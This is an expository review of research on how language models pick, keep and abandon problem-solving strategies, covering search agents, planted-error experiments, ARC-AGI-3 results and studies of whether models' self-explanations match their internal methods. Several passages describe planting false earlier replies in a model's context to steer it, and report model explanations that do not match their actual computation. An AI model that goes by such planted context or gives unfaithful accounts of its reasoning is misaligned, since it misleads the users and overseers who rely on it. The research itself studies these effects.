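An agent might switch less often after ten dead-end searches because a long context distracts it. To control for this, Xiao and Yu wrote a neutral history for each world, with the same number of searches and results and almost the same length, but with documents unrelated to either trail. If an agent switches less after the dead-end history than after the neutral one, the difference is due to what the searches found, not the amount of text.

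| | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
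| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine models. Xiao and Yu could not include a tenth, Claude Fable 5, because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.

With no history, every model switched in every run. Qwen3-Next's switch rate was 76.5 percentage points lower after the dead-end history. It was also 13 points lower after the neutral history, so Xiao and Yu could attribute that part of the drop to the extra context rather than the dead end. The neutral history did not change the other eight models' rates.

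Seven of the eight affected models still switched in more than 80% of runs, so the effect was usually modest. But the measure is lenient, because a single productive search counts as a switch, even a late one. The dead-end history also ended with an instruction to continue "from where you left off", which an agent could take as a request to keep following the committee.

Xiao and Yu then described the same dead-end searches either as the agent's own work or as the notes of a previous assistant. If the agents were reluctant to abandon their own work, they should have switched less when the searches were described as theirs. No model showed a detectable difference, and Qwen3-Next's results leaned toward switching more in that case. The agents seem to have followed the leads in front of them regardless of who had found them, so their persistence resembles a sunk-cost effect but seems to have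 a different cause.

An agent might react differently to a dead end that it reached by itself. In an exploratory version of their test, Xiao and Yu rigged the search tool to steer the agent's first five searches towards the dead end. Five of the ten models made a sixth search in fewer than half their runs. Qwen3-Next did so in only 25 of 200 runs, but it switched course in 24 of those. It usually failed by ending the search early rather than by persisting with the dead end.

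Resisting dead ends did not protect a model from other misleading starts. The order of search results affected MiniMax M2.5 more than any other model. Its rate of adopting the wrong answer was 66 percentage points higher when a document supporting that answer appeared first than when one supporting the right answer did.

### Investing more in a losing project

Sunk-cost experiments often ask people to put more money into a project that is going badly. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, a version of an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976. The model invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had performed, and then split another $20 million between the two.

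Staw's participants invested the most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, a pattern known as escalation of commitment. By this measure, the model cut its losses instead. It gave a failing division it had chosen $4.65 million on average, compared with $14.41 million when its choice had done well. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the failed investment.

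Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two other settings, but the evidence is weaker. When two copies of the model deliberated as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials. When one copy decided and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2%. Neither setting included a successful investment for comparison, and the published averages are inconsistent. The paper reports the average share of money for one division as 0.462 and 0.992 in two groups of nearly equal size but 0.487 overall, when the overall average should be about 0.73.

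In the remaining setting, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades. It gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. But the character's stock options depended on that division, and he was going through a divorce and paying a child's college fees. Supporting the division may have served the character's interests, or the model may have written what such a man would plausibly do. Barkett and colleagues did not test the same decision without these pressures, so the result does not show that past investment caused the choice.

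### How earlier mistakes narrow later attempts

A programmer who asks a chat assistant to fix a bug may receive the same failed solution several times, then get a working one immediately in a new conversation. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Pigeonholing* by planting wrong answers in the context. They presented some as the assistant's earlier replies, repeated up to ten times without objection from the user, and others as a suggestion from the user.

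Researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems that each model had failed at first. Compared with fresh attempts at the same problems, accuracy fell by an average of 36% after five planted mistakes from the assistant and 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. On a set of spatial puzzles, accuracy fell by 37% and 39%, respectively.

The models were often copying the planted mistake. Nam and colleagues gave seven small open-weight models science questions with four options and planted replies that chose a wrong option picked at random. If the models' errors were unrelated to the planted replies, about a third of their wrong answers would match the planted option, since three of the four options are wrong. The planted option made up 45% to 87% of the models' wrong answers after two planted replies, and 75% to 99% after ten. A model's initial accuracy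 on a question did little to predict its accuracy after the planted mistakes, so already knowing the answer gave it little protection.

*MemTrapBench* found that a long run of successes with one strategy can hide a shorter solution. Here the repeated answer was wrong, so past success did not justify continuing with it. Correct examples also narrowed the models' attempts. For one coding problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts, but only one after its context showed the same working solution five times. This loss of variety is not necessarily a mistake, because there is little reason to abandon a solution that works. The effect also varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro still wrote 50 different programs after a user suggested a solution, though these counts treat any difference in the text as a new program.

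A user's wrong suggestion can also make an agent less accurate by changing what it searches for. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user offered a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. This lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of nine models, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, up from 14% without a suggestion, so it found evidence for the right answer in about 21% of its runs, down from 76%.

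Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 40 points. The same instruction lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though the model opened opposing documents more often. More searching helps only the agents that had failed to find the evidence, not those that had read it and still answered wrongly.

Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted errors. These models were 43% more accurate than ordinarily trained ones when the errors appeared as earlier replies, and 60% more accurate when the user made them. But the training did not reliably help the models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. A model can resist a planted error by solving the problem as it would have without the error, but to recover from its own failure it also needs a better idea. Clearing the history, or having a controller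 decide when to restart, would remove the bad examples but also the record of what had failed.

### Leaving a promising approach too soon

Reasoning models can also switch approaches too readily, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They used cues such as "alternatively" to split the chains of thought of two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, into separate lines of reasoning. On average, wrong answers contained about five times as many changes of direction as right ones and were about three times as long.

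This correlation has an innocent explanation, since a model that does not understand a problem has good reason to try many approaches. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether the abandoned lines could have worked. In one example, QwQ had to analyse two equations and recognised at once that they resembled ellipses, which was a sound start. It dropped the idea after 411 tokens, went through 24 more, and guessed an answer after 7,681 tokens. The researchers score this waste as

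1 − 411/7,681 ≈ 0.95

The score is the share of a wrong response that comes after its first promising line, or 0 if there is no such line.

Two other models, given the correct answer, judged which lines of reasoning were promising. They found at least one promising line in over 70% of wrong responses. That figure is probably too high, because the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad lines in a validation test. If a response contained ten bad lines and the judges' errors were independent, they would approve at least one of them 87% of the time. A model that has the answer may also rate a line as promising even if the original model could not have completed it.

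An intervention gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues made words such as "alternatively" about 20 times less likely, relative to other words, during the first 600 tokens of each line of reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so some of its switches to a new approach had been harmful. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point, from 73.8% to 74.8%. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea did not help.

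A blanket penalty on switching also discourages switches that the model needs. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise treats hasty switching, rather than all switching, as the fault. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher method that almost eliminates words such as "wait" throughout the response. It cut the AIME 2024 accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 60.4% to 49.2%.

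Peng and colleagues developed a more selective remedy. Wherever a model changed direction, they made it finish the abandoned line of reasoning without switching again. If that led to the right answer, they trained the model to prefer the completed line over its original continuation. Across four models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points and responses became 19% to 35% shorter.

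Peng and colleagues tested whether such training could have made the models stubborn, especially as it included no examples in which switching was the better choice. They started the models off with a wrong first line of reasoning. Qwen3-8B still reached the right answer in 26.6% of cases after training, up from 23.5%, and the smallest model improved from 13.2% to 20.3%. The models had become more persistent without getting worse at recovering from a bad start, though they still failed to recover most of the time. Peng and colleagues did not compare these results with fresh attempts at the same problems, so it is unclear how many failures came from the bad start and how many from the difficulty of the problems.

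A model that switches approaches often may not be trying new ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research by Marjanović and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to versions of a problem that it had already explored. A model that cycles through the same few ideas gives up on each one too early but persists with the set for too long.

### Correcting an answer without outside help

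Asking a model to review its finished answer gives it another chance to change course. Several studies in early 2023 reported that this improved reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on information a user would not have. In those cases, the researchers had checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

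When Huang and colleagues removed this help, accuracy generally fell. GPT-4's score on a sample of GSM8K exercises dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review, whereas with the help it had risen to 97.5%. The models could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and the request for a review encouraged them to change both. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt's wording. One round of review cut Llama-2's score from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked the model to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer.

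Developers have since trained reasoning models to revisit and check their steps within the chain of thought, before they answer. An extra review after the answer now has mixed results. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) examined 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models. A second pass without new information lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. In most of the other tests it raised accuracy, sometimes by more than 25 points.

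Zhang separates the two effects of revision. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) · *r* − *a* · *h*

A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 initially answered 79.5% of GSM8K questions correctly. When it revised its answers, it corrected 48.1% of the wrong ones and changed 4.2% of the right ones to wrong, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. A model with the same two rates but an initial accuracy of 95% would lose 1.6 points, because it would have few wrong answers to correct. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy by revising even if it judges its answers as well as a weaker model that gains.

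Phi-4-reasoning-plus came close to that position. It started with 1,220 right answers out of 1,319, then corrected 27 wrong ones and changed 31 right ones to wrong. However, about half of its initial chains of thought hit a length limit before they were complete, so the result may not reflect how the model revises finished reasoning. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models.

A model may already contain the information it needs to make a better decision. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes research in which a model's internal activity indicated whether its answer was correct, but the model did not reliably use that signal to check itself early.

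Zhang used only signals from the first response, such as the model's confidence, to try to predict whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers selected this way raised it to 86.0%. The same approach failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on the questions about cause and effect. Revising everything would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it unchanged.

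## How does poor strategy selection make models brittle in unfamiliar environments?

A system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those in its training. Johnson and colleagues suspect that poor strategy selection causes much of the brittleness of current AI systems. Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four events:

1. A new environment breaks a condition that the system's strategy needs.
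2. The system does not notice.
3. It acts on the strategy anyway.
4. It misreads the results, and its next actions take it further off course.

The same thing happens to people. A visitor from Paris may look left before crossing a road in London, where the nearest cars come from the right. If the street is quiet, the visitor crosses safely and has no reason to doubt the habit, which makes the next crossing more dangerous.

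The fourth link is missing when a model answers a single question, such as the one about the car wash, and stops. In an environment, a model acts many times, and its theory of how things work determines what it tries next and therefore what evidence it sees.

A low score in a new environment is only weak evidence that poor strategy selection made the system brittle, because the system might instead have misread the environment, lost its record of earlier attempts, or never learned a strategy that would work there.

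### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of how models cope with unfamiliar environments. It is a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", and tried to make every game unlike existing ones. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

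A strategy in such a game is a plan based on a theory of the rules, and it fits only if the theory is correct for the current level. The player has to form a theory, test it, and replace it when it fails.

The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by a typical person who finished the level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, the model scores 25%. At 50 actions it scores 4%, and the test ends the attempt soon after, because the limit is five times the person's count. A model that uses fewer actions than the person gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third, so a model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. A score of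 1% therefore does not mean that a model solved 1% of the games.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people solved each game, not that everyone did.

The games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. Scores on the public set are less informative because those games are easier and developers can study them. The foundation wrote a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

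At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on the semi-private set, at 0.50%. One of the foundation's comparisons suggests that trouble reading the grid does not fully explain such low scores. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% inside a harness that researchers at Duke University had built using three other games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. So the model could carry out a winning plan in the first game but had not found one without help. That help went beyond a hint about strategy, however, because the harness also let the model run code to search its own history.

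### Three ways to lose

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reviewed 160 runs by two leading models of the time to find the beliefs behind such failures. On the semi-private set, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The reviewed runs came from the public games, where the foundation can publish every move along with the model's reasoning. The review found three common types of failure.

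The most common failure was to observe a real effect and build a false theory around it. In a game called cn04, the player has to fit shapes together at the right points. By its 23rd step, Opus 4.7 had correctly found that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it wrongly concluded that the aim was to make whole shapes overlap. It also treated irrelevant changes in the top row of the screen as signs of progress, so its mistakes looked like success, and it scored 0%.

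The second failure was mistaking an unknown game for a known one. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as a version of Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and scored 0%. Across the runs, the models compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others, then used actions to test rules from those games. This resembles the Einstellung effect, except that the new game need not be an altered version of the old one, since a superficial visual likeness was enough for the models to try the old rules.

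In the third failure, a model won a level with a wrong theory and carried it into the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The plan worked anyway because the level was forgiving. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus turned its theory into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

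A win is good evidence for a theory only if a wrong theory would probably have lost. Suppose a player starts out thinking that its theory has a 50% chance of being right, and that a right theory always wins the level. If a wrong one would win 90% of the time, the probability after a win should be

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

If a wrong theory would win only 10% of the time, a win should raise the probability that the theory is right to 91%. An easy first level lets a bad strategy pass, as the quiet street in London does. Both the visitor and the model need to account for how likely they were to succeed even if they were wrong.

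Other runs fit the chain less well. In ar25, Opus worked out by its fourth step that objects moved as mirror images, and much later discovered that the second level let it move the mirror line. Both beliefs were correct, but it then drifted into invented rules about punching holes and needing to flip something. Opus lost a correct theory here, rather than keeping a strategy that had stopped fitting.

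GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirror effect in ar25, but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on anything. ARC Prize describes Opus as committing to wrong theories and GPT-5.5 as failing to commit to right ones, so Opus abandoned ideas too late and GPT-5.5 too soon.

The review is limited evidence. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game, had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare it with the models' reasoning, and then had people check the findings. The agents come from the same two companies as the models under review. The review gives examples of each failure but no counts, so it is unclear how much more common the first one was. GPT-5.5's reasoning is not visible in the standard test, so its explanations come from separate runs in a mode that makes it explain every step, which may change how it plays.

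### What the harness had thrown away

OpenAI returned to the games after its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

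OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning from one action to the next and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. On the public set, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

The scoring formula squares efficiency, so a model could nearly triple its score by finishing the same levels in about 41% fewer actions. But GPT-5.6 Sol also got further, completing all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first under the official harness.

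OpenAI was testing its own product, and the headline figures combine the effects of the two changes. But both conditions used the same model, so its knowledge and training cannot explain the difference. Lost memory may therefore have caused some of what looked like bad judgement in the May review, at least for GPT-5.5.

The result started an argument about which harnesses are fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are open to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The distinction matters for strategy fit because a harness built for these games can contain its designers' ideas about how to play them. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one such system, in which GPT-5.6 Sol reached 85.1% on the public set.

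### Scores after September 2026

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives the model's scores on the semi-private set under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the visible notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve hidden reasoning between actions and to compact long conversations.

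| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely repeated claim that scores jumped from 7.8% to 99.9% compares results from two different harnesses. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. That is still an eightfold rise in less than a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is not comparable with these scores because it comes from the easier public games.

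Astra's score improved more from better access to its own past than from extra reasoning at each step. With the adapter, which provided that access, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort than it did with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort strongly affected its score in the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter.

Astra's low action counts are evidence against the claim that leading models are still poor at this task. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Testing a wrong theory takes actions, so a model that held on to many wrong theories for long could not have used so few, even if it eventually found the answer by chance.

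Astra's working notes are consistent with this. In one game it developed a shorthand for the length of each moving part and the order in which it planned to extend or shorten them. The foundation also tested Astra in a more elaborate harness where it could write programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to model their patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened. The second program automates watching for signs of failure.

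*OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a system built for these games, includes a log of such a check. The agent's theory was that filling three cups would win the level. It filled all three as predicted but did not win. It noted that it still had moves left, so running out of moves could not explain the failure, and concluded that filling the cups was not the goal. In the May review, by contrast, Opus 4.7 took a correct prediction about what an action does as support for a false theory about how to win.

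The higher scores may also reflect games that have become more familiar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles without using the actual ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

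Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the progress comes from the model having learned strategies that suit this environment. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model would notice a poor fit somewhere else. The same doubt applies to Astra, although the semi-private games are hidden and deliberately different from the public ones.

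More recent reports continue the upward trend. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter, and that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. These figures come from a short news article and need confirmation from the foundation. Even if the 100% score is right, it adds almost nothing to what was known, because a test on which models already score 99.9% can no longer measure improvement.

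### How people and models correct wrong theories

Scores do not show how often a player had to change its mind. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, studied this by asking people to think aloud as they played the public games. The dataset has 144 completed games by 64 participants. For comparison, the researchers collected 250 published runs by AI systems on the same games. GPT-5.6 Sol helped label the records, and the researchers checked samples of its work.

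They counted a wrong belief only if the player had accepted it, not just guessed it in passing. They then looked for later evidence that the player had replaced that belief. The model figures below come from 119 games that models completed in three purpose-built harnesses.

| | People (144 games) | Models (119 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs about a rule, later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
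| Failed plans, later recovered | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |
| Said they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation | 79 times | 29 times |

People corrected 73% of their recorded wrong beliefs and models corrected 76%, but these similar rates do not establish that the two are equally good at correcting wrong beliefs.

First, the counts record different kinds of evidence. The models averaged five wrong beliefs per game and the people one in every ten games, but models are unlikely to have been wrong nearly fifty times as often. Models write their theories down in reasoning, notes and code, where anyone can check them, while a person may notice something odd and try something else without saying so. If people correct many beliefs without stating them, the 15 recorded cases are an unusual sample. The sample is also so small that the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 15 runs from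 about 48% to 89%.

Both groups also include only games that the player won. A player who never gave up a disastrous theory would usually have lost, and that game would be missing from the figures, so the correction rates are probably higher than they would be across all attempts. The researchers also did not control which models took part, how much computing they used or how much of their reasoning was public. The harnesses gave the models memory and tools that the people lacked.

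In the study, successful models often revised a wrong theory, which we would not expect if the strongest version of the brittleness claim were true. A wrong belief also did not always prevent a win, since in 142 cases the models won the game without any sign that they had corrected the mistake. Some may have corrected it without saying so. In other cases the mistaken rule may never have mattered, as with the teleporting click in the first level of ka59.

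A remembered game is a reasonable source of first guesses about a new one, but it becomes a problem when the player ignores evidence against it. Such analogies looked like a cause of failure in the May review, but in the records people drew on them in 26% of their completed games, and models did so in 22% of theirs. One participant took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tried it, and rejected the idea when it did not work. A model that compared one game to peg solitaire went on to win.

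People and models differed more in how they explored. When people acted to gain information, 41% of the time they had no particular theory in mind and wanted to see what would happen, compared with 11% for models. Exploring without a theory can reveal things that a player who only tests its own ideas may miss. But the labels complicate the comparison, because the researchers put 36% of the models' information-seeking into a mixed category that they hardly used for people.

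The dataset also contains cases like the one in ar25, where a player abandons a correct theory. Astra abandoned 55 of 221 correct beliefs (25%) with the Standard harness and 4 of 132 (3%) with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's account that a model is less likely to lose its way when it can see its past reasoning. But the adapter hides much of that reasoning from observers. They found evidence that Astra had recognised a rule in only 41% of cases with the adapter, compared with 78% without it, even though Astra won all 25 games with the adapter and 12 without. Observers would therefore have missed any correct belief that Astra abandoned in its hidden reasoning.

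All these results come from one kind of environment. In its account of Astra's results, ARC Prize says the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and that the benchmark "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". ARC Prize does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

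ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one clear contradiction is enough to reject a theory. A doctor cannot conclude from one failure that a treatment is bad, because good treatments also fail some patients. The games also show when a level is complete, whereas someone who gives advice on a family quarrel may never find out whether it was good. A model could learn to test theories very well in ARC-AGI-3 and still have trouble telling whether its strategy fits a problem where feedback is noisy, late or absent.

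### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Physics offers a test outside games. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Someone who knows only the ellipses can predict where Mars will be next month but can't work out how strongly the sun pulls on it.

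In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of knowledge a model acquires. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had never seen.

The researchers then gave it some further training on a new task, which was to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

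*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

A model that had learned this law from the orbits should have picked up the new task easily. Its predictions were poor. To find out what rule they followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to the model's predictions for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

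*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which leaves out the distance altogether. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law for every sample.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaved as if it had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks. They found something similar in models trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. These models nearly always suggested legal moves, but did not seem to keep track of the whole board. On new tasks, they tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Knowing those moves is enough to make a legal one, but not to tell who has more pieces. Across several types of model, those that tracked the board better also did better on new tasks of this kind.

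These experiments support the first link in the chain, because a strategy that was excellent for one task stopped working when the task changed, although the planets and the laws governing them stayed the same. The experiments do not support the second link, because the orbit model wrote no reasoning, had no choice between methods, and had no way to say that its method did not apply. It could not have chosen Newton's law if it had never learned it. A model can therefore be brittle without any error in strategy selection if the right strategy is not available to it.

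*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it never did so accurately. In its internal map of space, a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the model could hardly have worked out a law that depends on them.

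In the new study, the researchers therefore gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small errors to these numbers during training so that the models would learn to tolerate their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions they gave a model. They then looked for known physical quantities in the model's internal activity and measured how well they could read off each one using *R*², where 1 is a perfect score.

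| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a hundred positions, the model fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did. With only two, it had too little of the path to fit an ellipse and came to represent the force instead, as Newton did. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

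The researchers directly varied how much of the past the model could see, so that change caused the change in its strategy. The ellipse was a reasonable choice. Models that saw more of the path made more accurate long-range predictions, because a small error in any one position matters less when there are a hundred positions. Training had selected the strategy that best suited the training task, but it would be less useful for calculating forces.

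Liu, Sanborn and colleagues suspect that a model with the Newtonian strategy would perform better in situations outside its training, but they call this speculation and did not test it. Their setting was also simpler than the original, with a single time interval between positions. Finding the force in a model's internal activity shows that the information is present, but does not establish that the model uses it to make its predictions.

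## Do models know which strategy they are using?

The orbit models produced only numbers, so researchers had to infer their method. A language model can describe its method, but the description may be wrong. A model that misidentifies its method will check the conditions for a method it isn't using, so it may miss that the one it is using doesn't fit the problem.

A solver can sometimes choose a suitable strategy without knowing which one it is using. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn from experience which strategy suits which problem, and people could do this without being able to name any of the strategies. But when experience doesn't indicate which strategy to use, a solver has to reason about its method, which requires knowing what that method is.

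Describing a method, sensing that it is going wrong, and acting on that sense are three separate abilities. A solver can sense that something is wrong and still describe its method incorrectly, just as a driver can realise she is lost but still believe she followed the map.

### How a model adds, and how it explains the sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from units that often stand for a recognisable concept, then traced which units influenced the answer.

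The model added 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum, with a unit for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating another for a sum near 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

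Carrying works for any pair of numbers if each step is right, but the model's method, in simplified form, works only if the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. With an estimate of 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten less than the true sum. A model that checked its work by going over the carrying would never check the estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever internal changes make its predictions more accurate, so its explanation need not match its method. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a compatible result, in which faithful self-reports emerged sharply during training, long after the ability to make the decisions.

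The finding comes from one model released in 2024, and the tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. But they tested the last-digit calculation directly. In one prompt, the model had to complete the year in a journal citation, and it did so by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the unit for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Models other than Claude also use unusual methods of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and propose that they add by manipulating this helix.

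Some self-reports are accurate. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues point out in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described how it multiplied 5 by the square root of 0.64 and rounded down. Models also have a good deal of general knowledge of strategies, and Johnson and colleagues note that models can sort maths problems by the procedure that solves them. But a model that can do this may still be unable to tell which procedure it has just used.

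People misreport their reasons too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts experiments in which Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose between faces, secretly swapped the faces, and then asked participants to explain their choice. Many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Johnson and colleagues describe two views of such reports. In one view, people observe their own thinking and report it. In the other, they see only the result and infer a plausible story about how they reached it.

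People can report what they attended to more reliably than they can explain why it led to a decision. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 − 1 can usually say so, but could not say how their memory produced the 96. The model's mistake therefore differs somewhat from the ordinary human one, because its explanation included carrying the 1, a step the researchers did not find in its calculation.

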